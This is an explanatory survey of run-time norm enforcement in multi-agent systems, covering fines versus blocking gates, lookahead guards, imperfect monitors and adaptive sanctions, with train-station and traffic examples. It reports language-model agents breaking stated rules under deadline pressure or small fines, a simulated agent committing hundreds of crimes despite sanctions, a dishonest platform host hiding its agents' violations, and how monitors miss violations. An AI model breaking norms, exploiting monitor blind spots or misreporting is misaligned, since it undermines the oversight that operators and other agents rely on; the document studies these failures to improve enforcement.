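# Run-time enforcement of social norms and role requirements in multi-agent systems

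## Norms, roles and enforcement while agents run

A multi-agent system is a set of computer programs, called agents, that share an environment such as a market, a building or a software project. Each agent chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. In most recent systems, a large language model makes these choices by reading a description of the situation and writing the next message or command. Agents can obstruct or cheat one another, or take over one another's jobs, so designers give them rules.

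A norm is a rule about what agents in a group must, may or must not do, and an agent may be able to break it. For example, suppose three agents maintain a company's billing software. The planner splits each request into tasks, the executor edits the code and runs commands, and the reviewer reads each change and approves or rejects it. An obligation requires an action, such as the executor running the tests before it hands over a change. A prohibition forbids an action, such as any agent deleting customer records. A permission allows an action without requiring it, such as the reviewer asking for a second round of tests.

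A role requirement is a duty, permission or prohibition that applies to an agent because of its position in the group, such as "only the reviewer may approve a change". Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre point out in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that norms in these systems usually address roles rather than individual agents. A designer can therefore lay out the organisation before knowing which agents will fill it, and a company can swap the model behind the executor and keep the rules. Whoever checks a role requirement has to know who acted as well as what happened, because the same approval is proper from the reviewer and a violation from the executor. Role drift occurs when an agent moves from its own function into those of others over a run, as when an executor gradually takes over approvals.

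Anagnou and Salge (2026) use "norm" more strictly in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. They count a pattern of behaviour as a norm only if the group's members maintain it by rewarding or punishing one another, and only if a similar group could have settled on a different pattern. Driving on the right qualifies, but animals drinking at the only water source in a dry landscape do not, because the landscape alone explains the pattern. On this view, a rule that a designer has just written down is at most a candidate for a social norm, because the group's members do not yet enforce it.

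### The enforcement loop

Run-time enforcement means acting on agents while they run so that their behaviour meets a norm or role requirement. It is a loop of specifying the rule, observing the agents, judging what they did, responding, and recording the result.

Specifying a rule means putting it in a form that a program or a person can check. Grossi and colleagues write a prohibition as "pre → [a]viol", which means that if the condition *pre* holds, doing action *a* always leads to a state that counts as a violation. For the billing team, *pre* could be "the tests have not passed" and *a* could be "the executor hands over the change". The formula doesn't specify how to punish or prevent violations, so a designer can replace an enforcement method that fails without changing the norm.

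A monitor observes agents and decides whether they have violated a norm. It can judge only what it observes, so it will miss violations the executor commits through a second command line that it does not watch. For its analysis, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) assumes a perfect judge, a function that returns 1 for any transcript that breaks the norms and 0 for any that satisfies them. Real monitors miss some violations and flag some compliant agents. A mechanism's false positive rate is the share of compliant agents it penalises. A monitor can look up whether the tests ran, but deciding whether the executor's message misled the reviewer takes interpretation, and the monitor is then often another language model.

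The violations a monitor catches also depend on what it reads. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental rule. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its explanation but still recommended a forbidden supplier. In the other 4%, the explanation never mentioned the rule, so a monitor that searched only the explanations for admissions would have missed those violations.

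The system can respond to a violation by blocking the action, rewriting a message, or warning, fining or removing the agent. It then uses its record of the violation in later enforcement decisions, because it can't raise the fine for a third offence without a record of the first two.

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, contrasts run-time rules with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Constitutional AI shapes one model's dispositions before it runs, while run-time rules bind every agent in a shared system, regardless of who built it or how it is inclined to act. Run-time rules also differ from checks made before deployment. Ghoroghi contrasts software that checks a building's plans against the regulations once, before construction,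 with agents that make decisions every day and so need continuous checks on their behaviour. An agent that passes every test before deployment may later meet a case that the tests did not cover.

Another reason to enforce norms at run time is that agents may have different owners. A company can train its own agent well and add safeguards, but its trading partners cannot see or rely on either. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) therefore puts the check at the point where one agent's action takes effect on another.

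### Blocking and punishing

Regimentation is enforcement that makes a violation impossible by blocking the action beforehand. A sanction is a consequence that follows a detected violation, such as a warning, a fine or removal. If the code repository accepts approvals only from the reviewer's account, it regiments the role requirement. If it accepts the executor's approval and the operator then suspends the executor for a day, that is a sanction. Grossi and colleagues picture the difference on a tree of possible moves. Regimentation cuts off the branch that leads to the violation, while a sanction leaves the branch in place and lowers the payoff at its end, so that taking it becomes irrational. (They keep the bare word "enforcement" for the second method; run-time enforcement covers both.)

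Some norms cannot be enforced by blocking, even though it looks safer than sanctions. A library can refuse to lend a book, but it cannot block a borrower from keeping one past the two-week limit. Ghoroghi finds a similar gap in buildings, where a controller can refuse a command that would overheat a room, but the room may still overheat because of something missing from the controller's model. The author of a rule also cannot foresee every circumstance, and a sanction, unlike blocking, still lets an agent break the rule when it has good reason to.

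A middle option is to let the action happen and undo it if the result is bad. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a rule against throwing a six. The only way to block a six beforehand is to ban throwing the die, but a system that can cancel throws can allow them all and cancel only the sixes. Software teams do much the same when they revert a change that broke something. Undoing works only for reversible actions, which excludes a payment to a stranger or a leaked password.

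An agent that has to apply sanctions may neglect its duty or punish the wrong party, so it needs norms too, and those norms need enforcing. Grossi and colleagues show that this regress stops only at a level where violation is impossible or the penalty follows automatically. A system of fines therefore usually relies on a mechanism that deducts the money without anyone's consent.

### When a penalty deters

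Suppose an agent gains *g* by violating a norm, the monitor detects a violation with probability *p*, and detection costs the agent a penalty *s*. Set the value of complying at zero. Violating is then worth *g* − *p* × *s* on average, and the penalty removes the incentive when

*p* × *s* ≥ *g*.

Suppose the executor gains 12 points by skipping the tests, because it finishes more tasks, and the monitor catches half of the skipped tests. The penalty must be at least 12 / 0.5 = 24 points to remove the incentive to skip. With a penalty of 20, the executor still gains 2 points on average by skipping, and with exactly 24 it breaks even. If the monitor catches only a quarter of the skipped tests, the minimum penalty doubles to 48 points.

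The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on why people obey the law. It assumes that the agent has some idea of *p* and *s*, and that the expected loss of points affects what it does next. Whether this holds for language-model agents is an open empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed.

In the purchasing experiment, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so compliance cost $2,400. When told only that the regulation required certified suppliers, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it returned to 100%. The deterrence condition predicts this recovery, since the expected fine now exceeded the saving. It does not explain the earlier fall, because a model that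 weighed only costs would also have broken the rule when no fine was mentioned. Okamoto and colleagues compare the fall to a well-known study of day-care centres, in which parents came late more often once a centre fined them for it, apparently because they took the fine for a price. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, complied every time with or without the small fine. The fines were only described in the prompt, and no agent paid one. Each figure also rests on at most 25 trials, which is too few to read much into small differences, but the 66-point drop is large.

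Anagnou and Salge argue that a sanction can work only if it threatens something in which the agent has a stake. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is under threat. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found an agent that sanctions did not deter. They simulated a town of ten agents, all running on one of xAI's Grok models, where agents could work, vote and talk but also punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. An agent called Anchor, whose profile asked it to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 827 of the 917 crimes in one study. In its reasoning, it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty. In the next study a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to its next crime was one game hour, meaning its next turn. For an agent like that *s* is in effect zero, so raising the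 detection rate will not deter it.

The town also shows how small *p* can become in practice. In one set of runs, an agent could report a crime, and the system proved the report with a probability taken from Australian police statistics. The agents committed 267 crimes and reported 43, of which 17 were proven. At that detection rate of about 6%, a gain of 12 would require a penalty of nearly 190. In a parallel set of runs, a signed record of every action made proof certain, but the agents reported only 11 of 260 crimes, so the overall detection rate was even lower.

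### Interaction traces

An interaction trace is the time-ordered record of agents' messages, actions and tool calls, together with any enforcement applied to them. A tool call is an agent's request to run an outside function, such as a web search or a file edit. A trace of the billing team might show that the planner assigns a task at 10:02, and the executor edits the invoice file at 10:09 and tries to hand over the change at 10:11. The repository rejects the change because the tests have not run, and the executor runs them at 10:12. The rejection is the most informative entry in this trace, but the executor's closing report, "task complete", would omit it.

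For this reason, the record should include refused attempts. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues blocked all crimes in their town, they counted no harms over five runs, but the trace held 37 refused attempts, 36 of them by Anchor. Recording alone did not make the town more stable in an earlier comparison, where they signed every action but attached no rule or penalty. A trace also needs protection against tampering. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses an append-only log, which lets the system add entries but lets nobody alter old ones.

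Transparency is the degree to which traces, rules and sanctions are visible to operators, to other agents, and to the agent whose conduct a trace records. Operators can use a trace to find out what went wrong, other agents can use it to decide whom to trust, and the recorded agent can use it to correct its mistakes. However, an agent that sees what the monitor detects may also learn which violations go undetected.

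### From social laws to prompts

The earliest work tried to make enforcement unnecessary. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) designed "social laws" in advance and proved what they guaranteed. Their example is a building full of mobile robots with many different programmers. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, none collide head-on, and they need neither a traffic controller nor a negotiation at each meeting. One crude law sends all robots along a single winding route through an *n* × *n* grid. It prevents every collision, but a robot may have to travel the whole grid, about *n*² steps, to reach a nearby square. The proofs hold only if the programmers obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer.

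Electronic institutions assume the opposite, that agents built by strangers may err or cheat. They are software environments that fix the roles, the permitted messages and the obligations, and hold every visiting agent to them. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presented a platform that could run any such institution from its written specification. Outside agents do not talk to each other directly. Each has a governor, a program that relays its messages to a scene manager, which checks them against the rules of the current activity. Only valid messages reach their recipients. The governor also keeps a list of its agent's obligations. For example, a buyer who accepts an offer acquires an obligation to pay, and payment clears it. In a sample auction, a buyer named BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the bid, the monitoring screen showed the failure,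 and the governor informed BIGWire.

AMELI could do this because its messages had a fixed form. Language-model agents write ordinary prose, and developers often assign their roles in prose too. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call this description a profile, which can be anything from a short job description to a full persona. The norm is often just another sentence in the same prompt, with no governor to enforce it, and models readily break it. When Okamoto and colleagues stated their regulation as a neutral fact with weak enforcement and had an employee plead a deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought only one, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise got no reliable improvement from a written ban on collusion in a simulated market,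 and returned to the older idea of an institution outside the agents.

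## A train station with gates and fines

AMELI controlled visiting agents mainly by refusing their invalid messages. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, presents a programming language that can also let a violation happen and then respond to it. Their example is a simulated train station where passengers ought to buy a ticket before they enter the platform or board a train. Checking every passenger at the entrance would cause queues, so the station lets everyone onto the platform and fines those without a ticket. Boarding a train without a ticket is a more serious violation, so the program uses a gate to prevent it.

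The language separates brute facts from institutional facts, a distinction drawn by the philosopher John Searle. A brute fact describes the physical situation, such as "the passenger is on the platform". An institutional fact describes what the situation counts as under the rules, such as "a violation has occurred".

A program begins with the brute facts at the outset: the passenger is outside and has no ticket. It then lists what each action requires and what it changes. Entering requires only that the passenger is not yet on the platform. Boarding requires being on the platform, and buying a ticket requires only not having one. These conditions say what is physically possible, and permission comes in separately, through "counts-as" rules that derive institutional facts from brute ones:

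on the platform, no ticket → violation 1

A sanction rule runs in the opposite direction, from an institutional fact to a new brute fact:

violation 1 → fined €10

A gate is a counts-as rule that ends in a special symbol, viol⊥, which the language never allows to become true:

in the train, no ticket → viol⊥

When the passenger attempts an action, the system works out the brute facts that would result and applies the counts-as rules to them. If viol⊥ follows, the system does not carry out the action. Otherwise, it carries out the action and adds any fines. The station needs no inspector because the system imposes fines automatically. The passenger need not understand the rules, since the system checks only the passenger's actions.

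### One traveller in three stations

In *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009) raised the fine to €25 and considered a fare dodger who plans only to enter and then board. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system, to compare the station with and without the gate at the train. Changing one rule moves the gate to the platform entrance, which gives a third version.

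| Traveller's move | Fine on the platform only | Fine on the platform, gate at the train | Gate at the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Outside, no ticket | Outside, no ticket | Outside, no ticket |
| Tries to enter | On the platform, fined €25 | On the platform, fined €25 | Refused, no fine |
| Tries to board | In the train, no further fine | Refused | Impossible from outside |
| Outcome | Travels for €25 | Stuck on the platform, €25 poorer | Stuck outside |

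In the version with only the fine, the model checker confirmed that the traveller always ends up paying, but it also found the run in which the traveller boards without a ticket. That version has no rule for a ticketless passenger who is already on the train, so the whole journey costs €25.

With the gate in place, no passenger boards the train without a ticket in any run, but only because the traveller reaches a deadlock, a point from which it cannot continue. Buying a ticket on the platform would open the gate, but the traveller's plan doesn't include that step, and the gate gives no explanation when it refuses entry. A better-written traveller would get through, so the deadlock here results from the traveller's design, though in other systems the gate is the cause.

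A fine can cause a new violation that the system misses. Aştefănoaei and colleagues imagine a driver who runs a red light and pays an automatic fine, which overdraws the driver's bank account. The bank's rules make an overdraft a violation too, punishable by a further fine. In the basic version of the language, the system checks for violations before it deducts the money but not afterwards, so it misses the overdraft. Repeating the check after every sanction fixes this, but badly written rules can then trigger one another forever.

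### Guards and norms without a deadline

The gate at the train station looks only one step ahead, checking whether the next state is forbidden but not where the traveller can go from there. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies how far ahead such a mechanism has to look. It models a system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. Every state has at least one move out, so a run goes on forever. A norm specifies which runs are acceptable.

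A guard is a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states it allows. It enforces a norm if at least one run remains possible and every remaining run satisfies the norm. It enforces the norm *perfectly* if it also leaves every compliant run available. A guard must also be free of deadlocks, so that an agent that has obeyed it so far always has an allowed next move. Because a guard takes account of history, it can block a move for one agent and allow it for another in the same place. This is less restrictive than deleting the move from the system in advance.

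The kind of norm determines what a guard can achieve. A safety norm requires that something bad never happens, such as a passenger being on the train without a ticket. Any violation shows up at a definite point in the run. A liveness norm requires that something good eventually happens, such as the passenger paying. No finite history violates this norm, because a passenger who hasn't paid after a year may still pay later.

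Suppose a traveller can only wait or pay, and the norm is "eventually pay". A guard that forces payment on the first move enforces the norm, but it also forbids waiting once and then paying, which is compliant. A guard that allows up to ten waits forbids waiting eleven times and then paying. To allow every compliant run, a guard would have to permit another wait after any number of waits, but then the traveller could wait forever. No guard can enforce this norm perfectly, however much computing power it has, because a run that breaks the norm looks at every moment like the start of a compliant one.

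A designer can avoid the problem by adding a deadline. "Pay within ten moves" is a safety norm, since it is violated as soon as the tenth move passes without payment. However, the deadline forbids some behaviour that the original norm allowed.

### A corridor with a forbidden exit

Even for safety norms, a guard can act too late. Alechina and colleagues give an abstract example that we can picture in the station. From the main hall, a traveller can go to a waiting room and stay there, or enter a one-way corridor. The corridor has two sections and then opens into a staff area, three steps from the hall, where passengers must never be.

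Let *W* be the guard's window, the number of steps it looks ahead. With *W* = 1, the guard allows the first section of the corridor and then the second, because neither is off limits. It then refuses the staff area, and the traveller is trapped. With *W* = 2, the guard detects the problem one step earlier, when the traveller is in the first section, but the traveller can already no longer return to the hall. The guard needs *W* = 3 to keep the traveller out of the corridor, which leaves the waiting room as the one allowed move. The shorter windows also keep the traveller out of the staff area, but they fail because the traveller reaches a point where every remaining move would lead to a violation and the guard has to refuse them all.

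The paper proves that for any safety norm on a finite map, one can compute a window long enough for perfect enforcement. The "canonical" guard achieves this by allowing a move whenever, as far as the window shows, a compliant run is still possible. For a norm of the form "always *p*", a window as long as the number of states is enough, though that is still very long for a large system. An endless run on a finite map must revisit a state, so if the agent can stay compliant forever, the guard can find a compliant loop within that many steps.

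Norms that only forbid certain states can be enforced with less computation. Before the system starts, the designer lists the forbidden states, then works backwards to add every state from which all paths lead to one. In the station, the list begins with the staff area. The designer adds the second section of the corridor because it leads only to the staff area, then the first section because it leads only to the second. The hall stays off the list because it also leads to the waiting room. At run time, the guard only has to refuse moves into listed states, so one step of lookahead gives perfect enforcement. Finding the shortest sufficient window for such norms is also manageable, because the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of states multiplied by the number of moves.

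The result for liveness norms is weaker. Let *L* be the number of steps needed to meet the norm from the least favourable starting state, ignoring states from which nobody can meet it. Alechina and colleagues state that the canonical guard enforces the norm with a window of *W* = *L*, but in general neither perfectly nor optimally. "Not optimally" means that another guard could allow more behaviour and still enforce the norm. *L* is at most the length of the norm's formula multiplied by the number of states.

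When the traveller can only wait or pay, *L* is 1, and the guard demands payment at once. With a longer window, such as *W* = 2, the traveller could wait forever, because payment would always still be possible within two steps. The same problem seems to affect the general result. Suppose the traveller must first walk into a ticket hall, where it can then wait or pay. *L* is now 2, but from inside the hall payment is always possible within two steps, so a guard with *W* = *L* would let the traveller wait forever. Counting the *L* steps from the start of the run, instead of from the traveller's current position, can restore the guarantee by again giving the norm a deadline.

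These results are for guards of a particular form. If a designer writes an arbitrary guard in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about past and future, it is much harder to check whether the guard enforces a given norm. The problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and the paper's upper bound on the running time is doubly exponential.

All of this also assumes a complete map of what the agents can do, which nobody has for an agent that writes its own commands. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitoring system for language-model agents, learns an approximate map by grouping situations into simplified states and estimating the probability of moving from each to the others. It can intervene when it predicts a violation. In experiments with autonomous driving and with embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body, it improved safety while preserving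 task performance. But a learned map cannot offer the guarantee that the corridor guard gives. The designer has to choose how much predicted risk is too much, and any limit will stop some harmless actions and let some violations through.

### Autonomy and irreversible violations

Several researchers see reasons to allow violations that a guard could prevent. Dastani and colleagues argue that blocking drastically reduces agents' autonomy and that tolerating violations makes a system more flexible. Modgil, Oren and colleagues, in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, add that only agents built to the right specification can join a system that relies on blocking. They expect agents to behave more responsively and intelligently when free to break norms. Criado, who works on monitoring under limited resources, also considers blocking too rigid for many domains.

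Part of this is an objection to guards that also block compliant runs. A perfect guard removes only the runs that break the norm, so an agent loses only the freedom to violate it. The argument from autonomy must then be that some violations are worth allowing, and some clearly are. Suppose the ticket machine is broken and a traveller has to reach a hospital. With the fine, the traveller boards and pays €25, and the railway is no worse off than if it had sold a ticket for that price. With the gate, the traveller misses the train, even though the railway could have recovered the fare through the fine.

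The argument works at the station because money repairs the damage. Suppose instead that the forbidden action is deleting the only copy of a company's customer records. A fine can't restore the records, so it protects them only if it deters every agent every time. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of deleting the records despite the fine, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 99% compliance rate, which would be excellent for train tickets, is therefore too low to protect the records. If an agent ever has a good reason to delete them, it can ask a person to open the gate.

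Hyland-Wood and colleagues modelled their simulated town on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which nothing enforced the rules and all ten agents in the town run by Grok died within four days. In their 18 runs with strict blocking, the system blocked all 341 attempted crimes, but sanctions did not stop Anchor, the town's main offender. The comparison shows what happens when an agent ignores penalties, but not how common such agents are. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the blocking system they tested.

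Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tried a compromise, a rule that allowed crimes up to a fixed budget and refused any beyond it. Every run stayed within its budget. Such a budget would cap the losses from fare dodging while preserving some flexibility, but the only acceptable budget for the customer records is zero.

Blocking can also cause irreversible damage. An agent moving the records to a new server might delete each batch from the old server before writing it to the new one. A guard with a short window might allow the deletion and then refuse the write because the new server is not approved for personal data, and the records would be lost. As in the corridor problem, the guard should have refused the first deletion. A guard also cannot protect against damage that does not pass through a command, as Ghoroghi's overheating room showed. So for an irreversible violation, blocking is the better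 choice only if the guard acts early enough to leave a safe alternative.

### Monitors that miss or misread events

Both the station and the guards assume that the system observes everything the agents do. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) drops this assumption. It treats a monitor as a function *m* that maps the actual run *r* to *m*(*r*), the set of runs the monitor cannot rule out. The monitor reports a violation if every run in the set breaks the norm, and compliance if every run complies. If the set contains both kinds, the monitor is undecided.

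A monitor that misses some events but misreads none still counts the actual run among the possible ones. When every possible run breaks the norm, the actual run does too, so this monitor never flags a compliant agent. It does, however, remain undecided about some real violations. A monitor that misreads events, such as a noisy camera, may exclude the actual run, so it can flag a compliant agent or clear one that broke the norm.

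In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) suggest adapting the norm to what the monitor can observe. In their example, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph on a road with a limit of 60, and the camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. They therefore enforce a weaker norm that forbids only 80. No driver then pays an undeserved fine, but drivers at 70 go unpunished. The paper gives a method for finding the best approximation, which misses as few violations as possible without punishing anyone unfairly. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the original norms.

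The other remedy is better observation. Bulling and colleagues show that two monitors can together determine whether a norm has been violated when neither can do so alone. In the station, a camera might record who is on the platform while the ticket office records who has paid, and catching a fare dodger takes both records. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such found that a monitor detects significantly more violations if it reconstructs the actions it did not observe. If a passenger was on the platform at noon and in the train at five past, the monitor can infer that the passenger boarded.

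A monitor that cannot decide whether a traveller is breaking a rule is a bigger problem for a gate than for a fine, because the gate must open or stay shut immediately. If it opens in doubtful cases, it lets some violations through, and the station then also needs fines. If it stays shut, it turns away honest passengers, and the railway cannot undo a missed train. A fine can wait until someone has checked the ticket records, and the railway can refund a mistaken one. The 2015 model by Alechina and colleagues reflects this difference. Their guard allows a move only if it is definitely acceptable given the guard's observations, whereas they recommend reporting a violation only if it definitely has happened or will happen. Errors about the past are especially troublesome for a guard because it chooses the next move from the whole history. If it has missed the traveller's turn into the corridor,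 it will go on choosing moves as if the traveller were in the hall.

Unlike a gate check, a fine can come late or never. Aştefănoaei and colleagues describe versions of their language in which monitoring and punishment run separately from the agents' actions. If the monitor checks only now and then, a shopper can take an item without paying and put it back between two checks, and the monitor will never detect the violation. Even a recorded violation may never be punished unless the designer guarantees that every sanction that remains due eventually takes effect. In all these versions, the gate check stays tied to the action itself, so it cannot come late.

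Observers may also have reasons to misreport. Modgil and colleagues consider a buyer whose finance department must pay a supplier within seven days. If the monitor relies on the supplier to report payments, the supplier can hide a payment and have the buyer punished. If the monitor accepts the finance department's message that it has paid, the department can send the message and keep the money. They conclude that the parties must agree in advance on what counts as payment and on whom they trust to observe it, such as the bank.

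Hyland-Wood and colleagues found both kinds of abuse when they divided their agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform dishonestly. The dishonest host let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The gate and the penalties both failed because they relied on the host's account of what had happened. When every organisation checked a shared, signed record for itself, the same attempts at cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

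## Traffic rules whose fines change during operation

The designer of the train station set its €25 fine before any passenger arrived. If the fine turns out to be too low, or if enforcing the ticket rule causes more trouble than fare dodging, the program cannot correct the problem. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) presents a system that changes its fines while the agents run. It bases the changes on records of which norms the agents obeyed and whether the system as a whole met its owner's objectives.

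Their example is a simulated two-lane ring road. A city council wants short trips and few stationary cars. It can't simply order cars to keep moving, because a driver stuck behind an obstacle has no choice. Instead, it sets a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars, and expects these norms to help. The system then works in a loop:

1. It monitors every car, records whether the driver obeyed each norm, and fines violators.
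2. It records the traffic conditions (many or few cars, obstacle or none) and whether traffic met the council's objectives.
3. It estimates how likely success is under each set of conditions.
4. If success is less likely than the council requires, it picks the conditions with the worst record and chooses new fines for them.
5. It applies the new fines and returns to step 1.

The fine for speeding can therefore be higher on a crowded road than on an empty one. To choose a fine it has never tried, the system must predict how drivers will react, and it bases this prediction on an estimate of their preferences.

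### What a driver would pay to speed

In the preference model, each driver ranks alternatives that combine a speed and a distance with the most the driver would pay in fines for each, such as "drive at 15 metres per second, paying up to 2, and stay half a metre behind the next car, paying up to 1". The driver takes the highest-ranked alternative that either obeys every norm or has enough budget for each fine it would incur. Some drivers care first about how they drive and use cost only to break ties, while others put cost first. A third kind puts driving first up to a spending limit and cost first beyond it.

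Each driver has a maximum budget *b* for breaking a given norm and a reason to break it whenever the fine *s* is no greater than *b*. This is close to the deterrence condition with certain detection, except that a driver whose budget exactly equals the fine still breaks the norm.

Suppose 60 commuters and 20 couriers share the ring road. Speeding saves five minutes a lap, and the monitor fines a speeding car at most once a lap. A commuter values a minute at €4, so would pay up to €20 a lap to speed, while a courier values a minute at €10 and would pay up to €50.

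| Fine per lap | Commuters | Couriers | Share of drivers with a reason to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | Speed | Speed | 100% |
| €30 | Comply | Speed | 25% |
| €60 | Comply | Comply | 0% |

The last column gives an upper limit on violations, since a driver who wants to speed may be stuck behind a slow car. With the €10 fine, the monitor might detect only 80% of drivers speeding.

Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that the system has a correct estimate of these preferences. They suggest that agents could declare them on entry, or that a program could infer them from past behaviour, but they test neither method.

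### Disobedience or a bad rule

The system uses the preference estimate to predict who will obey, and a Bayesian network to predict whether obedience will help traffic. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. Each variable has a table of probabilities, which the system fills in from its records. In this network, arrows run from the traffic conditions to the norms and objectives, and from the norms to the objectives. *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, introduced the network for norms that the system enforced by blocking.

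Suppose the council wants at least an 80% chance of success. On a crowded road, the records show success 90% of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 50% of the time when they break it. If *v* is the share of violations, then

*P*(success) = 0.9 × (1 − *v*) + 0.5 × *v* = 0.9 − 0.4*v*.

With the €10 fine, the violation rate *v* is 0.8 and the chance of success is 58%. To raise that chance to 80%, *v* must fall to 0.25. A €30 fine achieves this by deterring the commuters, although the couriers pay it and keep speeding. A €60 fine would also work, but the system selects the smallest change that reaches the target.

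A limit that is too low can cause jams. If success then occurs 60% of the time when drivers obey and 90% when they don't, *P*(success) = 0.6 + 0.3*v*, where *v* is the violation rate. With a €60 fine, everyone complies and the chance of success is only 60%, so raising the fine further changes nothing. Cutting it to €10 brings violations back to 80% and raises the chance of success to 84%.

The council sees roughly the same poor traffic in both cases, 58% and 60%, but the remedies are opposite. Compliance rates alone are not enough to choose the right remedy, because drivers may also be ignoring a harmful rule. The system has to compare success with and without compliance. Dell'Anna and colleagues call the relationship a positive synergy if success is more likely when agents obey the norm, and a negative synergy if it is more likely when they violate it.

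*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes an earlier experiment with a single norm, in which a speed limit of 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) proved harmful. When most drivers were cautious, only 10 of 256 combinations of fines met the target, and all ten required some drivers to break the limit. On a quiet road with an obstacle, for example, the violation rate had to be between 9% and 17%. The council would probably do better to raise such a limit, but this system could change only the fine.

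The comparison can also mislead, because cars in a jam cannot speed and the monitor records them as obeying the limit. Obedience is then associated with jams even if the limit did not cause them. Separating the records by density and obstacles removes some of this error, but jams can also form while those conditions stay the same. If nobody breaks a norm, the system also has no records of how violations affect traffic, unless it has previously tried a lower fine. The system checks whether each new fine improved traffic, which gives some protection against both problems.

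### Six ways to choose the next fine

With two norms and several traffic conditions, the system has many combinations of fines to choose from. Dell'Anna and colleagues propose six strategies that turn its records into advice, such as "reduce speeding and allow more close following". The system then searches for the nearest untried fines whose predicted violations fit the advice. To reduce violations of a norm, it considers only fines at least as high as the current one.

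This shortcut relies on a theorem that raising one fine never increases the upper limit on violations of any norm if all drivers have consistent preferences. A driver's preferences are consistent if the ranking of speeds does not depend on the distance, and vice versa. The search can still overshoot, because the upper limit may be well above the actual violations. Suppose 30% of drivers speed without a fine, and the estimated upper limit stays above 30% for every fine below 4. The search then jumps to 4, even if a fine of 2 would have been enough.

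Two of the strategies calculate how far violations must change, as in the example of the commuters and couriers. Naive sensitivity analysis makes this calculation for each norm as if the other stayed the same, but the system then changes both fines at once. The method called n-CPT sensitivity analysis takes account of both changes together. For two norms, it looks for changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ in the violation rates such that

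*P* + *a*Δ₁ + *b*Δ₂ + *c*Δ₁Δ₂ ≥ target.

*P* is the current chance of success, *a* and *b* are the effects of changing each violation rate alone, and *c* measures how much the effect of changing one rate depends on the other.

The remaining four strategies specify only the direction of change. One of them, State-based, distinguishes disobedience from a bad rule. When traffic is poor, it allows more violations of norms that do harm when obeyed, whether drivers mostly obey or mostly disobey. If they mostly disobey, it also reduces violations of useful norms. When drivers already obey useful norms and traffic is still poor, the designers have probably overlooked something, and new fines are unlikely to fix it.

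### The traffic experiments

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the strategies in the traffic simulator SUMO with 40 or 80 cars. The speed limit was 3 or 8 metres per second, and the minimum distance was 1 or 2 metres. "Rich" drivers would pay up to 2 to break each norm, "middle-class" drivers up to 1, and "poor" and "cautious" drivers nothing. Poor drivers drove fast when there was no fine, while cautious drivers chose to go slowly. The three populations were an even mix of the four types, one with 75% cautious drivers and one with 75% rich drivers. Testing each population with the four pairs of norms gave 12 experiments.

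Each of the two fines could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, giving 16 pairs. The system chose one pair for a quiet road with an obstacle and another for a crowded road without one, which made 256 possible settings. Every 25 simulation steps, it checked two objectives. The average trip had to take less than 2.5 times as long as on a free road, and fewer than 5% of cars could be stationary on the quiet road, or 25% on the crowded one. The required chance of success varied between experiments, so the number of settings that met it ranged from 3 to 96.

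The researchers started each strategy from all 256 settings and counted the revisions it needed. The table gives the averages for the easiest experiment and the two hardest, with a calculated figure for random search in the last row.

| Strategy | Information it uses | 96 good settings | 4 good settings | 3 good settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive synergy | Whether obeying each norm helps, given how often drivers now obey the other | 1.4 | 33.4 | 20.6 |
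| Combined synergy | Which combination of obeyed and broken norms works best, however rare it is now | 1.4 | 28.0 | 38.4 |
| Synergy+MLE | As Combined synergy, plus the likeliest pattern of compliance when traffic is poor | 1.2 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| State-based | As Synergy+MLE, plus the overall rates of compliance and success | 1.1 | 10.4 | 32.8 |
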